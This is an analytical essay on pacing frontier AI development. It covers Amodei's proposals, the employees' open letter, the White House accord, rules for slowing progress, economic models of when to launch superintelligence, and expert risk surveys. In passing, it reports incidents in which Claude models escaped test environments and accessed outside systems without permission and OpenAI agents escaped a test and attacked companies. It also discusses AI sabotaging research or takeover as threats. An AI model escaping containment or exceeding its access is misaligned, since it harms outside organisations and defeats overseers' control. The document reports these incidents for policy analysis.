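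If he is right, a careful company can do good by building the strongest models, partly because it can then study them. In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei compares alignment research on 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Those models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, but current models can, so researchers learn far more from them.

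A careful company can also influence its competitors. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top". Rivals can copy the safety techniques it publishes, and its commercial success shows them that a careful company can still make money. Competition for staff also puts pressure on them. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees similar effects with customers and the press.

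Amodei stresses that the Race to the Top does not mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. It could therefore reduce risk even if Anthropic were never first, provided that its rivals followed its example.

### Does a careful company make the race faster?

Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A leading company can do more to move its rivals towards safer practices, but it also gives them a stronger model to catch up with. He adds that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead.

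Zvi Mowshowitz responds to both admissions in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He argues that Anthropic, by racing to superintelligence, induces others to do the same. If a company can improve its rivals' behaviour from second place, its influence is a weaker reason to be first. Mowshowitz also considers Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate", so bringing every company up to them would not justify a faster race.

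Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent and falls by two percentage points with each extra year before superintelligence. A careful company persuades the industry to adopt practices that cut the risk by a fifth, to 16 percent, but competition from it brings superintelligence forward by a year, which adds two points. The risk ends up at 18 percent, so the company has reduced it overall. If the company's influence had cut the risk by only a twentieth, to 19 percent, the same acceleration would have raised it to 21 percent, higher than if the company had not existed.

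Nobody has measured either effect. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy, and says the company has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. But he has an obvious interest in believing this. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. He likes the recruiting story but worries that candidates may praise a safety practice mainly to show they would fit in at Anthropic. That would mislead other companies about how much recruits care about it.

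Some outside evidence suggests that Anthropic has influenced its rivals. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and later that month four rival developers agreed to independent audits in an accord at the White House. The Race to the Top predicts this, but the accord also followed a series of alarming security incidents, which could explain it without Anthropic's example.

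Anthropic's share price suggests that an AI company may be able to afford caution. On 30 November the company announced that it had delayed training its next model and would wait before using new models in its own research. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report relayed in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently did not think the delay would ruin the company.

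Critics can point to how far Anthropic has automated its own work. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company disclosed in June that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of its internal code. Despite its care, Anthropic has also reported four accidents in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. It also has a great deal of money at stake. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a leaked prospectus that set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

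We can't infer from this how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic, since its rivals already had plenty of reasons to race. The case for a careful company at the frontier depends on two unknown quantities, and it holds for some plausible values of them but fails for others. So founding such a company may have been a good gamble, but it was not robustly positive.

The need to study strong models has also become a weaker reason to build them. If outside evaluators can work inside AI companies, safety researchers can examine the strongest models without working for an organisation that trains them. A careful company can still help this research by letting evaluators in when others refuse.

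### The employees' letter

Pacing means limiting how fast the most capable AI systems improve, without stopping their development. In 2026 many people who build those systems began asking for this, or at least for the ability to do it. On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing, according to Axios. On 28 July employees of several companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

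The letter warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow too fast for people to understand or control. It also points out that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

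Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that the statement does not ask any company to slow down now. One policy expert who had spoken with many signatories told Nolan that they did not want a pause but wanted the option of slowing down later.

The letter had 1,224 signatories the day after publication, when Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In an early count, 546 Anthropic employees had signed, about a tenth of its staff, compared with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. A small minority of employees signed, though the share was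 much larger among the best-known researchers.

People signed for different reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" that humanity must slow down to survive. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan. Both could sign because the letter was modestly worded, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many signers would support an actual slowdown.

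Nate Soares thought the letter understated the danger. He says experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent. He argued that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would start a joint statement by praising the better commutes it could bring.

In a letter of 4 September published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies themselves to work together to pace AI development. The lawmakers wrote that this was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

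### Amodei's two essays

In June 2026 Amodei was asking for mandatory tests of dangerous capabilities and for government power to block models, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By September he wanted companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was his alarm at an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked outside companies.

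His September plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, its training methods and any promise to slow down. Banks sometimes have government supervisors working among their staff in a similar way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
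3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The second step needs government support because some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, mentioned antitrust law as one obstacle.

Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers could not have done much with the time. He now argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to improve alignment. The extra time would also give the public longer to decide how to use the technology.

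The November essay turns the plan into five principles for federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei wants the government to be able to block companies from releasing models commercially and from training or using them internally, under a defined procedure that guards against arbitrary decisions. States could pass stricter laws in most areas, and a company that obeyed the federal law could still be sued for harm it caused through carelessness.

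Acting on its own, Anthropic also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model, and that no incident had prompted the delay. A commenter there pointed out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which may be a bigger sacrifice than the delay.

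### OpenAI's position and the White House accord

OpenAI agrees that somebody may have to control the pace, but it wants governments to make the decision. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) argues that no single company should decide how fast AI advances. It proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, evaluate the most capable models before release. The center could recommend changes but not block a release, and if the center missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Federal law would also override state laws on the same risks.

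Under this plan, elected governments would know more about the pace of AI, but each developer would still decide when to release its own models. Amodei's proposals would give the government much more power.

OpenAI endorsed the July letter and said that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. By late September its chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling for slower development alongside Amodei, according to a headline in Open Magazine, which covered the White House meeting in *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Altman also said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". That day, the company launched a range of products that let AI act more independently. It was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

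That same day, 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of oversight for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and that stop it from hacking other systems
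- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law, but for now they are voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

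None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models, so a company could comply fully and still automate its research as quickly as it liked. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. So an auditor can confirm that a company's controls work as described even if those controls are too weak. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". The accord supports his first step, since embedded evaluators could act as the outside auditors, and the regular meetings might help with the second.

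### Four ways to pace AI

In August the AI Futures Project worked out what a government could actually require of American companies. Its proposals fall into four types.

| Rule | What companies would have to do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stop improving frontier models, for example by using all their computing power to serve customers | Companies could stockpile training data for when the pause ends |
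| Minimum shares of computing power | Use at least 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research | It gains most of its time early, when time is less valuable |
| Waiting period | Use only models that finished training at least nine months ago to help with AI research | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Cap on assessed risk | Keep the risk that outside assessors estimate below a limit, such as 1 percent a month | The estimates may be wrong, or companies may put pressure on assessors |

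The project regards the pause as a stopgap until a government can set up one of the other rules. Minimum shares would let companies keep earning money from existing models. Companies could cheat by getting a customer to generate training data with their models and hand it back. The project would therefore forbid them to buy AI-generated data or to train on their customers' data.

A waiting period that keeps the newest models out of AI research slows progress a great deal if AI can speed up that research enormously. If it can't, very little is lost, so sceptics have less reason to oppose the rule. The wait also postpones the time when a model is capable enough to sabotage research or to train its successor to share its own goals.

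A cap on risk comes closest to regulating what people care about and, unlike a limit on computing power, would reward a company for choosing a safer but less efficient design. But the example of 1 percent a month is less strict than it looks, because three companies that each ran that risk would reach a combined risk of about 40 percent after 17 months. The project chose the 1 percent figure because it assumes, for illustration, that a full-speed transition would carry a 75 percent risk of AI taking over, and that 40 percent is about the lowest risk the United States could achieve alone while staying ahead of China. It calls the limit "enormously high", and notes that American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours.

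Assessors' judgments are also easier to abuse than a limit on computing power, which applies equally to everyone. A government could use those judgments to punish a company it disliked.

### How much time the rules would gain

Amodei's speed limit would require a company to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates the limit's effects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Gould and Bostock ran the project's model separately and report the delay to superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026).

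| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

The delays are short because researchers keep working during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty on either side. Gould and Bostock's results don't independently confirm them, because both sets of results come from the same model.

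Lifland also makes the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by improving its models in many small steps, none significant by itself.

Even on these assumptions, a 60-day wait would gain about four months, while Amodei hopes for a year or two. His proposals would achieve that only if the agency made the wait much longer or other rules added more delay.

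Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining looks smaller still. In Lifland's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since a company may lose its lead by waiting six weeks without making much difference to when dangerous AI arrives. The delay could still be worthwhile if it keeps thieves from stealing the AI model.

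### An accelerationist case for pacing

Some people who want AI to advance quickly also support pacing. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) uses the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". One defense is that a serious accident could provoke restrictions far more severe than any pacing rule, so an accelerationist should accept a short delay now to avoid a long one later.

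Governments have already intervened abruptly. In the two months before the July letter, Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged that it had similar capabilities.

A 126-day delay matters to an accelerationist. About 170,000 people die each day, so the delay would lead to about 21 million deaths if superintelligence would otherwise have prevented every death from its first day. But if pacing lowered the chance of a long shutdown by 20 percentage points, it would save time on average as long as the shutdown would have lasted more than about 21 months (126 days ÷ 0.2). The argument fails for anyone who thinks a major accident is very unlikely, or that pacing would do little to prevent one.

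Accelerationists may also fear that a temporary limit will become permanent. One OpenAI employee who signed the letter told his accelerationist followers that he shared their hope of eliminating death and disease, and promised to fight an endless pause. He supported pacing because recent events had shown that alignment needs more resources than he had thought.

### Where Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree

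Lifland supports much of what Amodei proposes, including risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and government power to block dangerous models. They disagree most about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland and his colleagues think it will take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small, even with AI systems helping with safety research.

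These claims are compatible, since a fall from 75 to 40 percent, the project's example, would be a great reduction and still leave a terrible risk. Amodei's phrase "very small" is much harder to support, because he doesn't estimate how long it would take to reduce the risk to that level. Lifland reads him as implying that a slowdown within the United States might be enough, but concedes that Amodei never says so. Amodei's plan does include coordination with China.

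They also disagree about whether to pause. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. The AI Futures Project now wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about an agreement. This is firmer than its position in August, when its members disagreed about whether to begin aggressive pacing immediately.

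Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The project wants nobody to build AI that threatens humanity's existence until people know with high confidence how to make it safe. So if the evidence remains unclear, as it is now, Amodei would carry on carefully, while the project would want everyone to wait.

The project would also stop waiting if negotiations failed and China's leaders seemed determined to reach superintelligence regardless. It would then have American companies resume development as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down. In that case, it too would want comparatively careful companies to stay at the frontier.

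## Whose interests count, and how long a wait they justify

How long a wait is worthwhile depends on how quickly safety research lowers the risk and how much people lose in the meantime. On the person-affecting view, the main loss is the deaths of people now alive, while on the impersonal view it is the chance that something other than AI destroys civilisation first. Much of the dispute about speed comes from this difference.

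### A rule for when to launch

Binder (2021) built a very simple model of the choice, which Bostrom lists among earlier work on timing. Its only goal is to reach a successful launch of superintelligence, so it leaves aside the value of life before the launch. The rule follows in four steps:

1. Call the background hazard m. The chance of lasting t years without superintelligence is e^(−mt).
2. Call the risk that a launch ends in catastrophe r. The overall chance of a good outcome is then e^(−mt) × (1 − r).
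3. Waiting another year lowers the chance of lasting that long by a proportion of about m. It also makes the launch safer, which raises 1 − r by some proportion.
4. Waiting is worthwhile while the proportional gain in the chance of success is larger than m. The best time to launch is when the two are equal.

Suppose safety work removes a share s of the remaining risk each year. The chance of success then rises by s × r a year, which is a proportional gain of s × r/(1 − r). Setting this equal to m gives the risk at which to launch:

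r = m/(m + s)

If the risk is already below this level, the rule says to launch at once.

If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls continuously at 10 percent a year, s is 0.10. For people alive today, the relevant loss is their own death. If they have an average of 40 years left, m is 0.025, and the rule is to launch when the risk falls to 0.025/0.125, or 20 percent. That takes about 9 years, close to the 9.4 years in Bostrom's fuller model.

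For humanity as a whole, the relevant loss is extinction from causes other than AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, put the present yearly risk of a man-made existential catastrophe at about 0.1 percent, to match an often-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. With m = 0.001, the rule gives a launch threshold of 0.001/0.101, or about 1 percent, which takes about 39 years to reach.

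The table compares four launch dates on the same assumptions.

| Launch date | Risk at launch | Chance that a person alive today lives to see a successful launch | Chance that humanity reaches one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After 9 years | 20% | 64% | 79% |
| After 20 years | 7% | 57% | 91% |
| After 39 years | 1% | 37% | 95% |

In this example, everyone accepts the same starting risk and the same rate of safety progress, yet the launch date that is best for humanity is worse for people alive today than launching immediately.

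The answers differ so much because the acceptable risk is roughly proportional to m when m is small compared with s. Dividing m by 25 divides the acceptable risk by about 20. Safety work that cuts the risk by 10 percent a year takes about 30 years to lower it that much, which accounts for the whole gap between the two dates.

Both values of m are open to dispute. With the current death rate of 0.8 percent a year instead of 2.5 percent, the best time to launch for existing people is after about 19 years, at a risk of 7 percent. The true gap between the two views is therefore probably smaller than 30 years.

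The hazard to humanity could be much lower or higher than 0.1 percent a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural causes alone have less than a one in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year. If those were the only other danger, the best wait for humanity would be more than a century. But *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that a delay leaves humanity exposed to other dangerous new technologies. If these raised the hazard to 0.5 percent a year, the best wait would fall to about 23 years, when the risk from launching would be about 5 percent.

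The two views differ much more when safety progress is slow. If safety work removes only 1 percent of the risk each year, launching at once is best for existing people, even if the risk starts at 50 percent, while waiting about 170 years is best for humanity.

The person or government in charge may have yet another value of m. A government that cared only about its own survival, and saw a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a war, would launch at a risk of 9 percent. Better safety methods could lead it to launch sooner, and humanity would lose the extra years in which the risk might have fallen to 1 percent.

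### Uncertainty between the two views

Many people find both views partly convincing. They think it matters a great deal that their parents are about to die, and also that humanity has a future. In the example, they don't always have to choose between the views. Before year 9, waiting longer improves the odds both for existing people and for humanity, so a capability advance that moved the launch from year 8 to year 7 would be bad on either view. After year 39, launching a year earlier would be good on either view. Between those dates the views conflict, so a one-year advance is neither robustly positive nor robustly negative.

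If the starting risk is low enough, waiting no longer benefits both existing people and humanity. At a starting risk of 15 percent, launching at once is best for existing people, while waiting about 27 years is best for humanity.

Someone choosing a date can weight each view by how likely it is to be correct. Suppose the two views are equally likely, and a successful launch matters equally on both. The best date is then a compromise between 16 and 17 years from now, when the risk has fallen to about 10 percent. Existing people would have a 59 or 60 percent chance of seeing a successful launch, and humanity would have about an 89 percent chance of reaching one.

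This result depends mostly on the assumption that success matters equally on each view. Suppose instead that we add up lives across the views, and that a successful launch would lead to a thousand future lives for every person alive today. Someone who is 99 percent sure of the person-affecting view would still wait about 32 years, because a 1 percent chance that a thousand times as many people count outweighs the other 99 percent. With the numbers in Bostrom's astronomical waste argument, even a tiny amount of doubt about the person-affecting view would be enough to justify such a wait.

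A defender of the person-affecting view can object that this assumes the other view's way of counting. If people who may never exist have no claim on us, it is unclear why their number should decide the matter. But giving both views equal stakes is also a choice, with no obvious justification beyond fairness. Following whichever view seems more likely avoids comparing stakes, but then a tiny change in confidence around 50 percent moves the launch date by 30 years.

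None of these methods is clearly right. Equal stakes seems the most reasonable starting point for a decision that many people have to accept, since neither side can win just by naming a bigger number. It also supports a substantial wait in the example, though one far shorter than the longest.

### How much extinction risk growth can justify

People who wait also give up economic growth. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk faster growth could justify. As Bostrom summarises the model, a utilitarian planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. In the simplest version, growth stops when the planner turns the AI off.

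To compare growth with survival, we need to know how much consumption people would trade for a year of life. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. If each year the AI raises consumption by a proportion g and causes extinction with probability d, another year of it is worthwhile as long as g is greater than d × v.

Suppose the economy grows by 10 percent a year with the AI on, the extinction risk is 1 percent a year, and a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption (v = 6). The planner then gains 10 percent of consumption for an expected loss of 6 percent, so turning the AI on makes sense. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and v rises. The planner should turn the AI off when v reaches 10, and that date depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

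| How much welfare each doubling of consumption adds | When to stop | Consumption by then | Chance of extinction by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the previous doubling | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 71% as much | 8 years | 2.3 times | 8% |
| Half as much | 4.5 years | 1.6 times | 4% |

Economists call this property relative risk aversion, and the three rows correspond to values of 1, 1.5 and 2. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central estimate from the economic literature. At that value, the risk a planner should accept is less than a tenth, compared with a third at a value of 1. If the yearly extinction risk were 2 percent, the expected loss would be 12 percent of consumption, and the planner would never turn the AI on.

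*AI acceleration*, a Faster, please! newsletter post that mostly favours speed, says of Jones's results that even unlimited wealth might not justify much risk. If each doubling of consumption adds half as much welfare as the one before, infinitely many doublings add only a finite amount. In this example, they would raise the value of a year of life from 6 units to 7. A single gamble for infinite wealth would then be worth taking only if the risk of extinction were below one in seven.

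*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds a similar pattern in a model where the extinction risk rises as the economy grows. When relative risk aversion is above 1, the planner accepts very little risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow. At or below 1, the planner accepts far more, and faster growth makes a bigger difference. This supports Jones's result, but both models use the same kind of utility function, so an error in it could affect both results.

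Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than greater wealth does. If AI doubled everyone's remaining years and left consumption unchanged, a risk of up to 50 percent would leave people with at least as many expected years as before. A tenth car adds very little to a person's life, but another decade of good health may be worth almost as much as the previous one. In Jones's model, allowing AI to reduce death rates greatly increases the total risk the planner should accept.

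The value of longer life depends on whose interests count. For someone alive today, living twice as long is an enormous gain. For someone who counts all lives equally, the gain is smaller if the population would stay about the same size, because longer lives would partly replace the lives of people not yet born. So growth alone gives a fairly weak reason to accept extinction risk on either view. Longer life gives a stronger reason, but it has its full force only on the person-affecting view.

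### Spending instead of waiting

People can also pay to make AI safer, an option Jones considers in the working paper *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites it alongside *The AI Dilemma*.

A rough calculation shows why large spending on safety could be justified. If a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, 40 remaining years are worth 240 years of consumption. Lowering a person's risk of death by one percentage point is then worth about 2.4 years of their consumption, or 12 percent of it every year for 20 years. This counts only people alive today. If the same spending lowered the risk by only a tenth of a point, the justified amount would fall to about 1.2 percent a year. The answer depends heavily on how much the spending would lower the risk, which nobody knows.

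Effective safety spending is attractive on both views. In the launch example, suppose extra money doubled the rate of safety progress from 10 to 20 percent a year. Existing people would then do best to launch after 7.5 years at a risk of 11 percent, instead of after 9 years at 20 percent. For humanity, the best wait would fall from 39 years to 23, and the risk at launch would fall by half. Both groups would get a safer and earlier launch, so this spending comes much closer to being robustly positive than either speeding up or slowing down.

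### When faster growth makes humanity safer

Bostrom's case for speed is strongest for those who care mainly about people alive today. Philip Trammell, an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argue that people who care about humanity's long-term survival also have reason to favor faster progress.

Their argument starts from state risk. Suppose humanity has to pass through three stages of technology before it is safe, with yearly extinction risks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 percent. If each stage lasts 50 years, the total chance of extinction is about 18 percent. If progress is twice as fast, each stage lasts 25 years and the chance is under 10 percent. Faster progress looks reckless at the time because it brings the dangerous middle stage forward, but people also leave that stage sooner.

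Staying in any of these stages forever would be fatal. At a risk of 0.1 percent a year, humanity would have less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 5,000 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than it is today, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

If technology never becomes safe, though, catastrophe is certain however fast it advances. Trammell and Aschenbrenner see rising wealth as a reason to expect safety. Poor societies accept dangerous technology because they badly need what it produces, while rich ones can give up some consumption for protection. Risk may therefore rise and later fall as an economy grows, as pollution sometimes does, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In their model, humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely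 only if relative risk aversion is above 1. The same condition makes Jones's planner cautious, because people who soon get little benefit from extra consumption are willing to give it up for safety.

The main example assumes that technology grows by 2 percent a year and that a planner discounts future welfare at the same rate. The yearly risk is 0.1 percent today and begins to fall in about 25 years. In this example, humanity's chance of surviving is about 65 percent, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

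That is a large benefit if the leap adds no risk, but it is small compared with most estimates of the risk from superintelligence. If the leap itself carried more than about a 1.1 percent chance of extinction, it would leave humanity worse off. An AI advance that skipped a decade of ordinary dangers would therefore have to be very safe to be worthwhile.

The result also requires that everything affecting risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the danger grows with the level of technology, but protective policies and tools improve only as time passes. If technology advances slowly enough, the yearly risk falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving. Speeding up technology alone can make the total risk infinite, which reduces the chance of survival to zero.

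Faster AI could easily resemble this example. Companies can train stronger models sooner by buying more chips, but new laws and international agreements may take as long as before. AI could also speed up safety research, which would make the example fit less well.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that their argument is not a case against regulating dangerous technology, since growth lowers risk in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. They also assume that governments choose the best policy given how much they value the future, though they cite other researchers who think real policy falls far short. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) note in *Technology Speed Limits* that both this model and *The AI Dilemma* treat the risks as known, which leaves out what people might learn by waiting.

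### If building superintelligence is itself the danger

Superintelligence is probably closer to a step risk, and hurrying does not reduce a pure step risk. If humanity has to take three steps that each carry a 5 percent chance of extinction, it has about an 86 percent chance of surviving all three, whether they take 10 years or 100. Stopping before the last step would raise that chance.

The speed of progress affects total risk if it changes how dangerous each step is. Doubling the speed halves the time each step takes, so total risk stays the same if the danger per year also doubles. If the danger per year quadruples, perhaps because developers skip tests in their hurry, total risk doubles. If the danger per year rises by only half, total risk falls by a quarter.

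In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, good policy makes faster progress look much safer, because the planner spends more on safety when progress is rapid and risky. With the values in their main example, doubling the speed would lower total risk as long as the yearly danger, before any extra safety spending, rose less than 32-fold. This result depends partly on the assumption that one safety measure can cover many developments at once. Monitoring waste water for new diseases protects against several risky experiments, but each laboratory still needs its own safety equipment.

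The generous limit also applies only after society has begun to sacrifice consumption for safety, which happens about 25 years from now in the main example. Until then, doubling the speed raises total risk if it more than doubles the yearly danger. The example is too simple, because real societies already spend something on safety, but it gives little reason to be confident that hurrying now would be safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that this part of their work is not a thorough study of step risk.

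Their later claims are more limited. In the 2024 version, they say that concern for long-term survival should typically favour faster technological development. In the abstract of the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say that the safest rate of growth is typically positive and "may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a post on a business blog, faster growth increases step risk if danger rises more than in proportion to speed. In that case, the safest speed is above zero as long as any state risk remains.

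2PM's result that the safest speed is above zero rules out stopping forever, but that speed could still be well below the present speed of AI development. The result therefore doesn't fully support 2PM's conclusion that people should express caution by steering technology and never by slowing it down.

State risk remains even when the main danger is a step, because existing AI systems can cause harm while developers prepare the next one. Gan points out that slowing down adds months of exposure to those systems and leaves the step risk unchanged unless people use the time to make the step safer. In Gan's model, safety research can do this because what researchers learn now makes every later system less dangerous. If the research achieves nothing, slower development raises the total risk.

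Under Binder's rule, if the starting risk is 50 percent, a short wait helps humanity when safety work removes more than 0.1 percent of the remaining risk each year, and helps people alive today when it removes more than 2.5 percent. If safety work removes 10 percent a year, the first year of waiting makes a successful launch nearly five percentage points more likely, and the background hazard to humanity reduces that gain by only about 0.05 points.

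## How large the risk is, and whether extra time reduces it

The best date for building superintelligence depends heavily on the chance that building it ends in catastrophe and on the share of that risk that safety research removes each year. Nobody has measured either number, but researchers have asked experts to estimate the chance of catastrophe, and the answers range from about 2 percent to above 90 percent.

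### What experts estimate

The most widely quoted figure comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent among 1,321 responses. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high numbers. The question set no deadline, and it combined extinction with a future in which people survive but lose control.

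Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to take the survey, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that such questions promote the idea that AI is an existential threat. If many sceptics declined for the same reason, the survey overstates how worried the field is. Only about one in seven of the invited researchers took part, so answers from the rest could have changed the result a great deal.

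Estimates can depend heavily on who is asked. When the organisers of a Harvard event on existential risk put nearly the same question to their audience, the mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent. People who attend such an event are not typical, and AI had also advanced considerably in the two years since the first survey.

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a more recent panel of experts estimated in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. They gave separate estimates for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

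| AI progress up to 2030 | Median chance of catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The difference of eight percentage points by 2100 is the closest these surveys come to an estimate of how much risk faster progress adds. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. But slow progress until 2030 may mean that superintelligence is too hard for anyone to build this century. Some of the eight points would then come from superintelligence not being built at all by 2100, so the forecasts would be weaker evidence about the value of having it later.

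The panel's question also excludes a takeover that most people survive and includes disasters from which humanity would recover. Forecasters of this kind have underestimated AI progress before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, did so on three well-known tests.

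*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives figures that sound more alarming. Late in 2025, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The study's examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a bad enough year of cybercrime could cause losses that large. The experts thought only five of the 24 risks would still exceed 10 percent if people took practical precautions.

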